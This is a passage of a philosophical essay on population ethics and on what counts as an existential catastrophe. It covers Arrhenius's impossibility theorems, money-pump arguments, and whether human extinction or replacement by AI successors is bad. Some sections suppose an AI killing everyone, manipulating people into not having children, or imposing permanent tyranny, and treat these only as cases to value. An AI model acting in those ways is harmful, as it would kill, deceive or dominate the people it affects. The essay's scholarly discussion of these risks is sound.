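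The argument can be repeated, and each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about a million billion people with welfare a little over 1, and by the same reasoning their world seems no worse than the original. Parfit called this puzzle the Mere Addition Paradox. He used the name Repugnant Conclusion for the stronger claim that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be *better* than a population with excellent ones.

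Some people reject the step that adds the extra billion, and others accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius has tried to close off both exits. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, reported a proof that replaces the controversial principle behind the added billion with weaker conditions. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, also stops assuming that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. The proof uses five conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

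- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Limited priority.** A slight gain for one person doesn't justify dropping some large number of people from excellent lives to barely good ones.
- **No elitism.** Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
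- **No sadism.** For some number of miserable lives, adding them is no better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many of those there are.
- **Quality.** For some number of excellent lives and some number of horrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the horrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations meets all five conditions. The total view fails Quality, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. Ranking populations by average welfare fails No sadism. If a million people have welfare 100, adding one life at −100 leaves the average just under 100, while adding a million lives at 1 lowers it to about 50, so the average view ranks adding the miserable life as better.

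Arrhenius concludes from his theorem that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. Many rankings are still possible, but each breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't settle which condition to give up, and people who choose differently will put very different values on a huge future, so it bears directly on the dispute between Asha and Ben. It matters much less for comparing a tyranny with a free society of the same size, where, leaving aside the rulers, Dominance is nearly enough to settle the comparison.

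Better information about welfare helps with Arrow's problem but not with Arrhenius's theorem, which holds even for someone who knows exactly how well off everyone is and can compare any two people's welfare.

The theorem also assumes that if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Some philosophers would rather give this up than any of the five conditions. Arrhenius, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, argues that the proofs don't need this assumption. When the conditions are restated as conditions on what people ought to choose, they lead to situations in which every available option is wrong.

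A different reply rejects the assumption that a finite series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that each of the theorems needs this assumption. Someone who denies it can hold that no number of barely good lives adds up to an excellent one, and can then keep all of the conditions. But Thornley thinks the impossibility returns when we rank risky prospects instead of populations that are certain to exist.

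Allowing some pairs of populations to go unranked does not by itself avoid Arrhenius's impossibility result, because he already allows for this. But his conditions require one population to be "at least as good as" another, and a defender of incompleteness could weaken this to "not worse than", which is not transitive. Two billion people at welfare level 80 may be no worse than a billion at 100, and four billion at 64 no worse than two billion at 80, while the four billion are still worse than the original billion. However, the ranking would then give no guidance on many of the choices that population ethics is supposed to help with.

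### Preferences that run in a circle

The flat-hunter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is easy to exploit. Suppose she holds the lease on A. A letting agent offers her C instead for £20, then B for another £20, then A for £20 more. She accepts each offer because she prefers the new flat to the one she has, and she ends up back with A and £60 poorer. This sequence of trades is called a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a similar example of a professor choosing between contracts, and defends the conclusion that circular preferences are irrational.

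An obvious reply is that she should look ahead. If she knows about all three offers, she can see that accepting the second will lead her to accept the third and buy back her flat. She prefers keeping C to buying back her flat, so she swaps once and stops.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent first offers to let her keep flat A, with no further offers, for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers her B. If she refuses that, he offers her C, and if she refuses everything she keeps A for nothing. She knows all of this and reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so she would take B, which she prefers. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A even with the fee. So she pays to keep A, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three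 offers.

A weakness of earlier money pumps for people with foresight is that they assumed a person would go on reasoning well, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this assumption is unnecessary when each recommended choice ends the series, as it does here.

She could still decide at the outset to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this response, relying on the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still reachable from there, not on earlier plans or missed chances. Someone who rejects that principle has little reason to worry about the money pump.

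Even if the argument works, it shows that circular preferences are a mistake, not that people have them. It arguably weakens the incoherence objection, because it gives a person who finds a circle in her values a reason to remove it. But it doesn't determine which preference she should change, and her attempt to remove the circle may fail, as Grace's fruit example illustrates.

### How much consistency a verdict needs

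Suppose one person has the group's circular preferences. She prefers the galaxy to the Earth, the Earth to the machines, and the machines to the galaxy, but she prefers all three to a permanent tyranny. She can consistently judge the tyranny worst, even though her preferences among the other three are circular.

She can't say that the tyranny loses a large fraction of the value of the best future, because she has no best future. That would require a V that gives the galaxy a higher number than the Earth, the Earth a higher number than the machines, and the machines a higher number than the galaxy, which is impossible. She also can't average over the three, so Greaves's inequality is undefined for her, even though she has no doubt about the tyranny.

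She can partly get round this by comparing the tyranny with each good future separately, using the same kind of gamble as before. Suppose she would prefer a one-in-ten chance of the galaxy, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of the tyranny, and would say the same with the Earth or the machines in place of the galaxy. Then the tyranny is worth less than a tenth as much as each of them, even though she has no favourite. For the contented valley, she might take the gamble on the galaxy but refuse the gamble on the Earth, and then she has no verdict.

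Circular preferences among good futures can still lead to harm. Gustafsson extends his money pump so that the victim pays over a million dollars to keep what she already has. A society with circular values could in principle follow its preferences in the same way until it had given up most of what it has, even though it would know that this result was terrible.

### Testing a verdict on several standards

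People whose values conflict may leave some pairs of futures unranked rather than have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For example, someone might be unable to say whether a comfortable humanity on Earth is better or worse than a galaxy of happy AIs with no humans in it. This doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If she did, adding one happy person to either future would make her prefer that future, but it doesn't.

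Gustafsson thinks a money pump can show that this is irrational too. The agent might swap the Earth for the AIs, since neither seems worse, and then swap the AIs for a slightly poorer Earth, which also seems no worse than the AIs. She would end up with a poorer Earth than the one she started with. She could protect herself by never accepting anything worse than what she has already given up, but Gustafsson's principle about earlier choices rules that out. The dispute matters more for an agent that has to trade than for someone who only wants to know which futures are terrible.

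An incomplete ranking can be described as a set of admissible standards, meaning all the standards of value that a person's or a society's judgements leave open. One future is definitely better than another if it is better on every admissible standard. Greaves makes a similar point about probabilities. If the evidence permits more than one reasonable set of them, the claim that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe may be true on some and false on others. Its truth can also depend on the choice of V. An event is firmly an existential catastrophe if it satisfies the inequality on every admissible standard, and firmly not one if it satisfies the inequality on none. If it satisfies the inequality on only some, there is no firm verdict.

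The table below applies this test to four futures, using three standards. Total welfare adds up the welfare of all beings. The human-centred standard counts only human lives. The autonomy-centred standard measures how far humanity or its chosen heirs decide their own future. On each standard, extinction is worth 0 and the expected future 100, so with α at 90%, a future counts as a catastrophe if it is worth less than 10. The numbers are illustrative.

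| Future | Total welfare | Human-centred | Autonomy-centred | Catastrophe on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent tyranny | −20 | −20 | 2 | All three |
| Humans kept as a reserve | 1 | 20 | 5 | Two |
| Flourishing AI successors, no humans | 90 | 0 | 5 | Two |
| Comfortable stagnation on Earth | 1 | 90 | 80 | One |

Only the tyranny is firmly a catastrophe. If α were 50%, the threshold would rise to 50 and the reserve would also become a firm catastrophe, but the AI successors and the stagnation would still get no firm verdict.

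Every human is dead in the third row, so an extinction claim is sure to pass the test only if nothing of value replaces humanity.

The test is only as good as its list of standards. Adding a standard can remove an outcome from the list of firm catastrophes but never add one, so a writer can count more outcomes as firm catastrophes by admitting fewer standards. Someone who admits only total welfare will count the reserve and the stagnation too. Cremer and Kemp accuse the field of doing roughly this.

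### Putting rival standards on one scale

Averaging the three columns would give an answer for every row. With equal weights, the tyranny scores about −13, the reserve 9, the AI successors 32 and the stagnation 57, so the first two count as existential catastrophes and the other two do not. Averaging assumes that a point is worth the same in every column, and it is not clear what would make that true.

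*Beyond Existential Risk* lists five ways to set the exchange rate between theories of value. Each makes the theories agree about the size of something:

- **Range:** the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes.
- **Best-zero:** the gap between the best possible outcome and one with zero value.
- **Worst-zero:** the gap between the worst possible outcome and one with zero value.
- **Variance:** how widely value is spread over the possible outcomes.
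- **Standard value:** the gap between two chosen outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world except that somebody stubbed a toe today.

"Possible" here means possible given the laws of physics and the resources within humanity's reach.

The choice can decide whether an event is an existential catastrophe. Someone might give equal weight to Asha's values, on which the galactic future is worth a million, and Ben's, on which it is worth 200. The same event as before removes a 1% chance of settling the galaxy.

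If the chosen outcomes for Standard value are extinction and the earthbound future, which Asha and Ben both put at 0 and 100, their numbers can stay as they are. The average expected value falls from about 5,100 to 100, or 98%, so the event is an existential catastrophe. Best-zero instead scales both of their galactic futures to 100, which makes the earthbound future worth 0.01 to Asha and 50 to Ben. With only the exchange rate between their values changed, the average expected value falls from about 25.8 to 25.0, or about 3%, so the event is far from an existential catastrophe.

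There is no agreement on which method is right, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything. Variance and Standard value have a further problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates it with theories about how much better the best use of resources is than ordinary uses. Suppose the ratio is a thousand under one theory and a hundred thousand under another. It would be odd to be a hundred times more confident in the modest theory, since so little is known, so the extreme theory dominates the average. But a theory with a ratio of ten billion would dominate in turn. The expected value is then undefined, much as it is for a game whose possible prizes grow as fast as their chances shrink.

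Testing each standard separately avoids these problems because it never compares numbers across columns. Its firm verdicts also hold under any weighted average, since a future worth less than a tenth of the expected future on every standard is worth less than a tenth on the average too, whatever the weights and exchange rate. The tyranny counts as a catastrophe on every method in the list.

### When even extinction gets no firm verdict

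Extinction scores 0 in all three columns, and it always counts as a catastrophe because each of these standards ranks the expected future above extinction. Some of the views Greaves mentions may not rank it higher.

Suppose we also admit a suffering-centred standard on which the expected future is worth −10, extinction 0 and the tyranny −500. Extinction is no longer firmly a catastrophe, because it is an improvement on this standard. The tyranny is still worse than the expected future on all four standards, and on this one it is also far worse than extinction. The inequality can't capture this, because its benchmark requires extinction to be a loss. But Greaves expects that people who doubt the badness of extinction would still want a concept of existential catastrophe, and would probably apply it to a permanent totalitarian takeover. With enough disagreement about value, then, a permanent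 tyranny caused by AI can count more firmly as an existential catastrophe than AI killing everyone.

Admitting more standards would eventually remove the verdict on the tyranny. The ruler's ranking puts his regime at the top, and it may be consistent. But if consistency is enough to make a standard admissible, there is no firm verdict on a famine or a massacre either, since somebody's consistent ranking will favour those. The objection would then apply to every claim that something is bad, not just to claims about humanity's future.

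## Whether extinction counts as a catastrophe on every view

The suffering-centred standard simplifies views that some philosophers hold. Others think a world without people would be neither better nor worse than a world with them, or that intelligent machines could replace us without loss. The claim that extinction would be a catastrophe can therefore need a standard of value both to settle who has to die out and to explain why that would be bad.

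### Who has to die out

On the simplest definition, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*. It goes extinct when its last member dies, which a biologist could confirm without any view on ethics. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that many people would stick to this definition. In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and in a third, every human being leads a wretched life. The species still exists in each case, but she suspects that most of us would think humanity was over.

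She concludes that "humanity" should mean human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. "Flourishing" then plays the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition. By her definition, a regime that made everyone miserable enough would drive humanity extinct even with eight billion people still alive, and observers who disagreed about how much misery that takes would disagree about whether extinction had happened. Her definition captures much of why people care about extinction, but for a forecast it seems better to count living people and argue separately about which kinds of survival would be as bad as extinction.

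Machines raise the opposite difficulty, since they might have everything people value in humanity except being human. Greaves cares about intelligence and sentience rather than species, so she thinks replacement by an AI with both need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Ord also counts any new moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity". Finneron-Burns disagrees, holding that humanity would have ended even if the machines could do everything humans can.

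She accepts that anyone who says this has to explain why it matters that the scientists and musicians have human bodies. Her suggestion draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may not matter to the cosmos who writes the music, but we feel a kinship with our own kind. That seems a good reason to mourn humanity even if its successors thrive. It's a weaker basis for her further conclusion that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. A woman can love her own family most and still think it better for strangers to have good lives than for nobody to have one. Derek Shiller went to the opposite extreme in 2017, arguing that if AIs would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them.

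Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out for ever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, and normative extinction, in which it leaves successors that lack some attribute or capacity that matters. Most threats don't require a choice between these definitions. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the sooner humanity ends, however we define it, the more likely its end is to coincide with that of *Homo sapiens*. If an engineered virus killed everyone next year, for example, there would be no successors to assess. AI is an exception, because an AI that killed us might itself be a candidate for successor. Whether it was a worthy one could depend on whether it was conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

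### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The difference resembles the one between dying and being dead, and a person can dread one without dreading the other.

Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad insofar as it made people suffer or die early against their will. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts theories by what they add to it. On an equivalence view, the badness of extinction consists entirely of the suffering and the early deaths. On a further-loss view, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. Pro-extinctionists believe that this absence would be better than our continuing to exist.

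If a catastrophe killed the whole population over a week, nearly everyone would agree that it gets worse as the deaths mount, whichever of these views they hold. They would disagree about the last death. Equivalence theorists think the catastrophe stops getting worse at that point, further-loss theorists think it suddenly gets much worse, and pro-extinctionists think things improve. In 1984, Parfit gave the best-known argument for the further-loss view. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only the total war ends everything that might have come later.

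Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but thinks it still gives people very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. No other catastrophe could kill more people. Those living through it might also suffer in ways that people in lesser disasters don't, because they couldn't comfort one another with the thought that the world would go on.

Further-loss theorists agree that extinction would involve a further loss but disagree about what would be lost. Some count the happiness of future people, and others the arts, a finished science, the memory of the dead, or the only creatures we know of that act for moral reasons. They can therefore judge the same extinction differently. Someone who cares mainly about finishing science might not much mind if humanity ended once science was complete, whereas someone who counts future happiness would.

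### Four ways for AI to end humanity

An AI might kill everyone violently, with drones and engineered pathogens, or instantly, without warning or pain. It might persuade people, without coercion, to stop having children, so that the last person dies of old age in about 120 years. Or people might die out in this voluntary way and be succeeded by AIs with excellent lives.

| Case | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
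|---|---|---|---|
| Violent killing | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths | Terrible, and the lost future makes it worse | Terrible, though what follows is an improvement |
| Instant, painless killing | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Bad in any case | Most condemn the killing and prefer the result |
| Persuasion not to have children | Not bad | Bad, perhaps enormously | Good |
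| Voluntary replacement by flourishing successors | Not bad | Depends on what the successors preserve | Depends on why humans should go |

People disagree even about extinction caused by violent killing. The consensus view is that extinction would be bad in so far as it involved suffering and early death, which leaves open whether it would be bad overall. David Benatar, the best-known living pro-extinctionist, condemns any extinction brought about by killing, but he also thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. Someone who held both opinions could consider the killing a terrible crime and still rank the world after it above the world without it. So nearly everyone would forbid the act, but they would not all rank the outcomes the same way, and V in Greaves's inequality ranks outcomes. A few people would not forbid the act either, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, a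 group that urges somebody to release designer pathogens until no humans are left.

Equivalence theorists disagree about whether killing everyone instantly would be bad, because they disagree about whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus held that it doesn't, since once someone is dead there is nobody left to harm. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to say that nothing bad happens when an AI kills eight billion people in an instant. That implication seems a better reason to doubt Epicurus than to worry less about the AI.

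An equivalence theorist has no objection if the AI used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, but may object if it exploited people's weaknesses, since the choice was then hardly theirs. The last generation might also suffer, with nobody younger to run the hospitals. Benatar himself suggests that creating some new people might be justified so that extinction happens in phases. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a very strong form of the further-loss view. He saw nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

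Further-loss theorists disagree about the last row, in which machines succeed humans. Successors with excellent lives make up for the loss if what is lost is future happiness, but not if it is humanity in Finneron-Burns's sense. Pro-extinctionists disagree too. Benatar would object to the successors because he wants no more conscious life of any kind, while the verdict of an environmentalist who wants humans gone would depend on how the machines treat other animals.

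If the AI killed everybody before the successors came, all three groups would count the deaths as bad. But someone who adds up welfare impartially would have to accept that enough happy machines could outweigh the deaths. Torres adds that people who all say "we should avoid human extinction" may agree on much less than they think, since some may define "humanity" as broadly as Bostrom does, which could include the machines.

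### People who would never be born

Many people arrive at an equivalence view through person-affecting ethics. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that there would be nothing bad about everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if the species ended as a result, and that we therefore have no duty to perpetuate it. A common version of this thought is the procreation asymmetry, which holds that adding a life that isn't worth living makes the world worse, but adding one that is makes it neither better nor worse.

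Nils Holtug and others have objected that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. Among billions of future people, a few are bound to be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery is a reason not to create them, but the happiness of everyone else is not a reason to create them.

Mogensen answers that this argument relies on a hidden assumption, that something bad and something neutral always add up to something bad. He uses a few invented people to show why anyone who accepts the asymmetry should reject the assumption. The numbers are lifetime welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

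| World | Dina | Emil | Faye |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World B adds two lives worth living, Emil's and Faye's, to world A, so by the asymmetry it is no worse than A. World C has the same three people as B, but Emil's life is now miserable and Faye's is better. C is better than B because Faye gains more than Emil loses. C therefore can't be worse than A, because then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. Faye's good life has made up for Emil's miserable one, so a future with some miserable people in it need not be worse than no future.

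But neutral additions cancel good things too. Suppose Dina could have a welfare of 6 instead of 5, but Emil would then exist with a welfare of 1. This seems better than Dina alone at 5, since she gains and his arrival is neutral. A world with both of them at 5 would be better still, because it is equal and has a higher total. Yet that world is no better than Dina alone at 5, since it only adds Emil. So the world with Dina at 6 and Emil at 1, which is worse than both at 5, can't be better than Dina alone at 5 either.

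Mogensen infers that people who accept the asymmetry may struggle to show that humanity's survival is better than extinction, even if they value it for reasons other than future people's happiness. The example has a more alarming consequence if Dina's extra unit of welfare is the years she gains because an AI doesn't kill her. If the birth of later generations can cancel that gain, a world in which everyone is spared and has descendants needn't be better than one in which everyone dies now. To explain why killing everyone would be wrong, people who accept the asymmetry then need an objection that doesn't depend on comparing the two worlds.

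Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Those objections are enough to condemn an AI that kills everyone, but they do not apply to a voluntary extinction that hurts nobody.

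Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) see more wrong with extinction than this. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, they reply to Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who both deny that preventing the births of people with good lives is part of what makes extinction wrong. The dispute is over what Finneron-Burns and Frick assume about merely possible people, and whether such people can have claims on us.

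Frick gives a different reason why extinction would be bad. He thinks humanity is valuable in itself, for its language, art, science and moral sense, and that recognising this value involves wanting humanity to last. This doesn't mean wanting as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Someone who cherishes a forest needn't plant others, but has to replace some of its trees as they die. Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves such an attitude, given what it has done to its own members and to other species. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against counting any value of this kind in addition to the welfare of future lives.

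### When an empty world looks better

Karl Popper wrote that pain "cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. Taken literally, this implies negative utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, however much happiness comes with it. Popper later disowned that reading. In 1958 R. N. Smart tried to refute negative utilitarianism by imagining a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Everyone who went on living would suffer at least a little, so a negative utilitarian should want somebody to use it.

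Mogensen points out that the argument overlooks animal suffering. To be sure of reducing suffering, the weapon would have to kill every creature that can feel. A negative utilitarian might not welcome an AI that wiped out only humans, and would be appalled by one that went on to create vast numbers of suffering minds. Mogensen adds that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, though many accept milder views that give suffering extra weight.

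Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He concludes that, since every life contains some pain, coming into existence is always a net harm. Like Holtug's objection, this argument counts a combination of a bad thing and a neutral thing as bad.

Benatar grants that a life with a little pleasure and no pain at all would be no worse than never existing. Compare such a life, with a welfare of 1 in each half, to a life with 5 in the first half and −1 in the second. Most people would choose the second life despite the pain. If it is better than the first, which is no worse than never existing, then it can't be worse than never existing either. Mogensen argues that to avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it's ever worth going through pain at one time for the sake of greater happiness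 at another. This reply works against the abstract argument, but not against someone who concludes from slavery, hunger and disease that the human future will contain more misery than happiness.

Even the total view, the usual basis for opposing human extinction, could favour it if animal welfare is included. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. Many writers think these birds have lives not worth living, but the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk concluded in 2011 that broiler farms don't cause suffering on a large scale. Someone who adds up welfare across species may need to resolve this disagreement before deciding whether it would be good for humanity to survive.

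Even someone who isn't pessimistic about life may doubt that a longer history is better. Mogensen considers perfectionism, the view that what matters is excellence, for example in art or science, and finds it more plausible to average excellence than to add it up. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career would arguably have been a greater achievement had he retired after *Apocalypse Now*. A perfectionist might similarly prefer that humanity end near its peak rather than spend a million comfortable years in decline.

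### What a warning about AI has to claim

The claim that killing everyone would be terrible does not imply that it would be as bad as losing an astronomically valuable future. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and lives of a hundred years, about 500 trillion people would yet be born. Someone who counts each of those lives as much as a present one will regard the deaths of eight billion people as less than 0.002% of the loss, whereas on an equivalence view those deaths are the entire loss.

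People who warn that AI may kill everyone need to assume only that this would be terrible. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected toll of 80 million, roughly the number who died in the Second World War, and wanting to prevent that doesn't require a theory of humanity's potential.

The argument that extinction is a catastrophe on every view works only if the AI kills people. A warning that AI may lead us to stop having children, or may replace us without force, depends on either an attachment to our own kind or a further-loss view, which holds that extinction is bad beyond the harm it does to individuals. Both are contested, so such a warning is about as open to the incoherence objection as one about the contented valley.

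Writers need the claim about an astronomical future to argue that extinction would be vastly worse than a disaster that spares 1% of the population, or that tiny reductions in risk matter more than large benefits to people now alive. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI by a year would cut the chance of its killing everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, but 30 million people would die because new medicines arrived a year later. Someone who counts only the living would oppose the delay, because it would avert eight million expected deaths and cause 30 million. Someone who also counts Sagan's 500 trillion future people would put the benefit at about 500 billion lives and support it. If the delay cut the risk by half a percentage point, it would avert 40 million expected deaths among the living alone, and both would support it.

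## Outcomes short of extinction: collapse, dystopia, stagnation and mediocre futures

The futures short of extinction that have been called existential catastrophes range from ones almost everyone would dread to ones many people would happily move to. In 2013 Bostrom sorted all existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

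- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation may collapse for good, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or level off.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity gets there but realises only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right. Sometimes things begin well and then decay, for instance because rival factions burn up resources in a race to settle space.
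- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity gets there with good prospects and loses them later, perhaps to hostile aliens.

Ord's list is shorter. As Cremer and Kemp summarise it, humanity can lose its potential through extinction, an unrecovered collapse or a permanent dystopia.

Bostrom treats extinction and permanent stagnation as purely descriptive categories, because an observer could tell that humanity had stopped short of technological maturity without judging whether that was bad. Only flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. He also says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. On this account, people with incoherent values could still identify permanent stagnation, though they might not agree that it was a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

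But Bostrom's general definition mentions "desirable future development", and a world could stagnate without losing much that its people desire. He argues that a mature civilisation could use its resources to produce astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so losing the chance to become one is, on the face of it, an enormous loss. That argument needs a standard of value like Asha's, even though "permanent stagnation" sounds like something that could be measured without one.

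### How much agreement each outcome needs

The outcomes below run from the one that needs least agreement about value to the one that needs most.

| Outcome | What someone has to accept to call it a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Permanent tyranny with mass misery | Lasting misery for nearly everyone is terrible |
| Permanent return to foraging | Civilisation is worth far more than whatever foragers would gain by its absence |
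| Prosperity without some important good, such as freedom | The missing good accounts for most of a future's value |
| A society better than ours that falls far short of the best possible | The best possible future is the right thing to compare it with |
| A comfortable world that never expands | Value keeps growing with the number of lives or the scale of civilisation |

The tyranny counted as a catastrophe on every standard in the earlier table, and people can condemn it without agreeing on how good the alternative would have been. The same goes for Bostrom's example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, provided nobody ever reverses the situation.

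Bostrom notes that people would probably rebuild civilisation even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery needs an even more peculiar cause, one strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It must also strike again whenever people rebuild, whatever they have learned from the last collapse. The chance that the cycle continues falls with each repetition.

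Cremer and Kemp say that by permanent collapse Ord means a lasting return to life without agriculture. They object that he doesn't explain why farming, cities, writing or states bring humanity closer to its potential, and that someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. They have a point about foraging as a way of life, but hardly about the transition to it. The Earth could feed only a small fraction of today's population by hunting and gathering, so billions would starve if such a collapse happened. Condemning the million years of foraging afterwards, unlike condemning the starvation, requires a view about which goods matter most.

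Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation include a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without "some other crucial ingredient". He doesn't say what the ingredient might be. If it is freedom, most people would agree that the future has lost something. To agree that it is a flawed realisation, they would also have to think that happiness without freedom is worth only a small part of what was possible.

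Bostrom handles such doubts by allowing an outcome to count as an existential risk when we reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad. He imagines an event whose only effect is to reduce biodiversity, and people who don't know whether biodiversity matters for its own sake. If they are sure that the loss wouldn't be good, the mere possibility that it is bad gives them a reason to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to the happy world without freedom, as long as nobody thinks the lack of freedom is an improvement. It helps less with a humanity that never leaves Earth, because some people think that settling the galaxy would spread suffering and that staying at home would be better. Uncertainty here gives reasons both for and against preventing that outcome.

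### Whether "potential" means growth

Critics of the field have focused most on the comfortable world that never expands. It is a catastrophe under only one of the three standards tested earlier, total welfare.

Torres told the magazine Mindplex that people first defined existential risk as anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom's 2002 definition isn't worded that way, but Torres's description is closer to what Bostrom meant by "potential", since his list of failures included a "technological arrest" in which the transition to a posthuman world never happens. A blog post called *Longtermism is merely a more acceptable mask for transhumanism* quotes Torres's fuller account of the ideal, which includes subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior species, and colonising the universe so that enormous numbers of happy beings can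 live in computer simulations.

In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods object to the word "plateauing". As they describe it, humanity plateaus if people fail to live much longer, to remove most causes of suffering, and to become far cleverer than anyone alive now. They recall that Picasso, on seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, supposedly said that modern artists had invented nothing. Later art did not make the cave paintings obsolete, and they argue that technology isn't the only measure of how rich human experience can become. A civilisation with fixed technology could keep changing in other ways for a very long time.

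Schuster and Woods also find the concept of existential risk too narrow. Bostrom classed genocide as a terminal but local risk, and so not an existential one. Schuster and Woods reply that the perpetrators of a genocide seek to remove a way of being human permanently, which sounds much like curtailing humanity's potential. Torres's essay in Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), opens with a similar exclusion by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it led to runaway warming.

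Bostrom could answer that he is measuring how much of the future an event destroys, not how wicked it is. But he also uses the measure to set priorities, with uncomfortable results. Genocide, which nearly everyone agrees is terrible, falls below his threshold for existential catastrophe, while a pleasant but stagnant world, which would horrify far fewer people, falls above it.

Cremer and Kemp add evidence that the ideal behind "potential" is a minority view. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas if somebody explained them, and that an unpopular ethical view may still be correct.

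Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, grants that many of these criticisms succeed against Bostrom but denies that they apply to newer definitions such as Ord's. Ord's definition doesn't mention technological maturity, and he would leave later generations to work out what humanity's potential is. Schuster and Woods nevertheless accuse him of treating a plateau as an existential failure, citing his phrase about destroying humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't mention plateaus. Cremer and Kemp argue, more convincingly, that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on space settlement and human enhancement. They think a neutral definition can be worse than Bostrom's in one respect, because readers may not notice an author's unstated values and so can't reject them as easily as stated ones.

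Belfield seems right about the definition, and Cremer and Kemp seem right about how people use it. Someone with Ben's values can accept Ord's definition and still deny that a comfortable stagnation destroys much potential. But Ben should be wary of borrowing Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, because that figure depends on which futures Ord counted as catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp say journalists repeatedly report it as the chance of extinction.

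Stagnation could also increase existential risk, which is a reason to avoid it even if filling the galaxy has no value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping technological development is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. Once it does, further development can reduce the danger by producing protective technology and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

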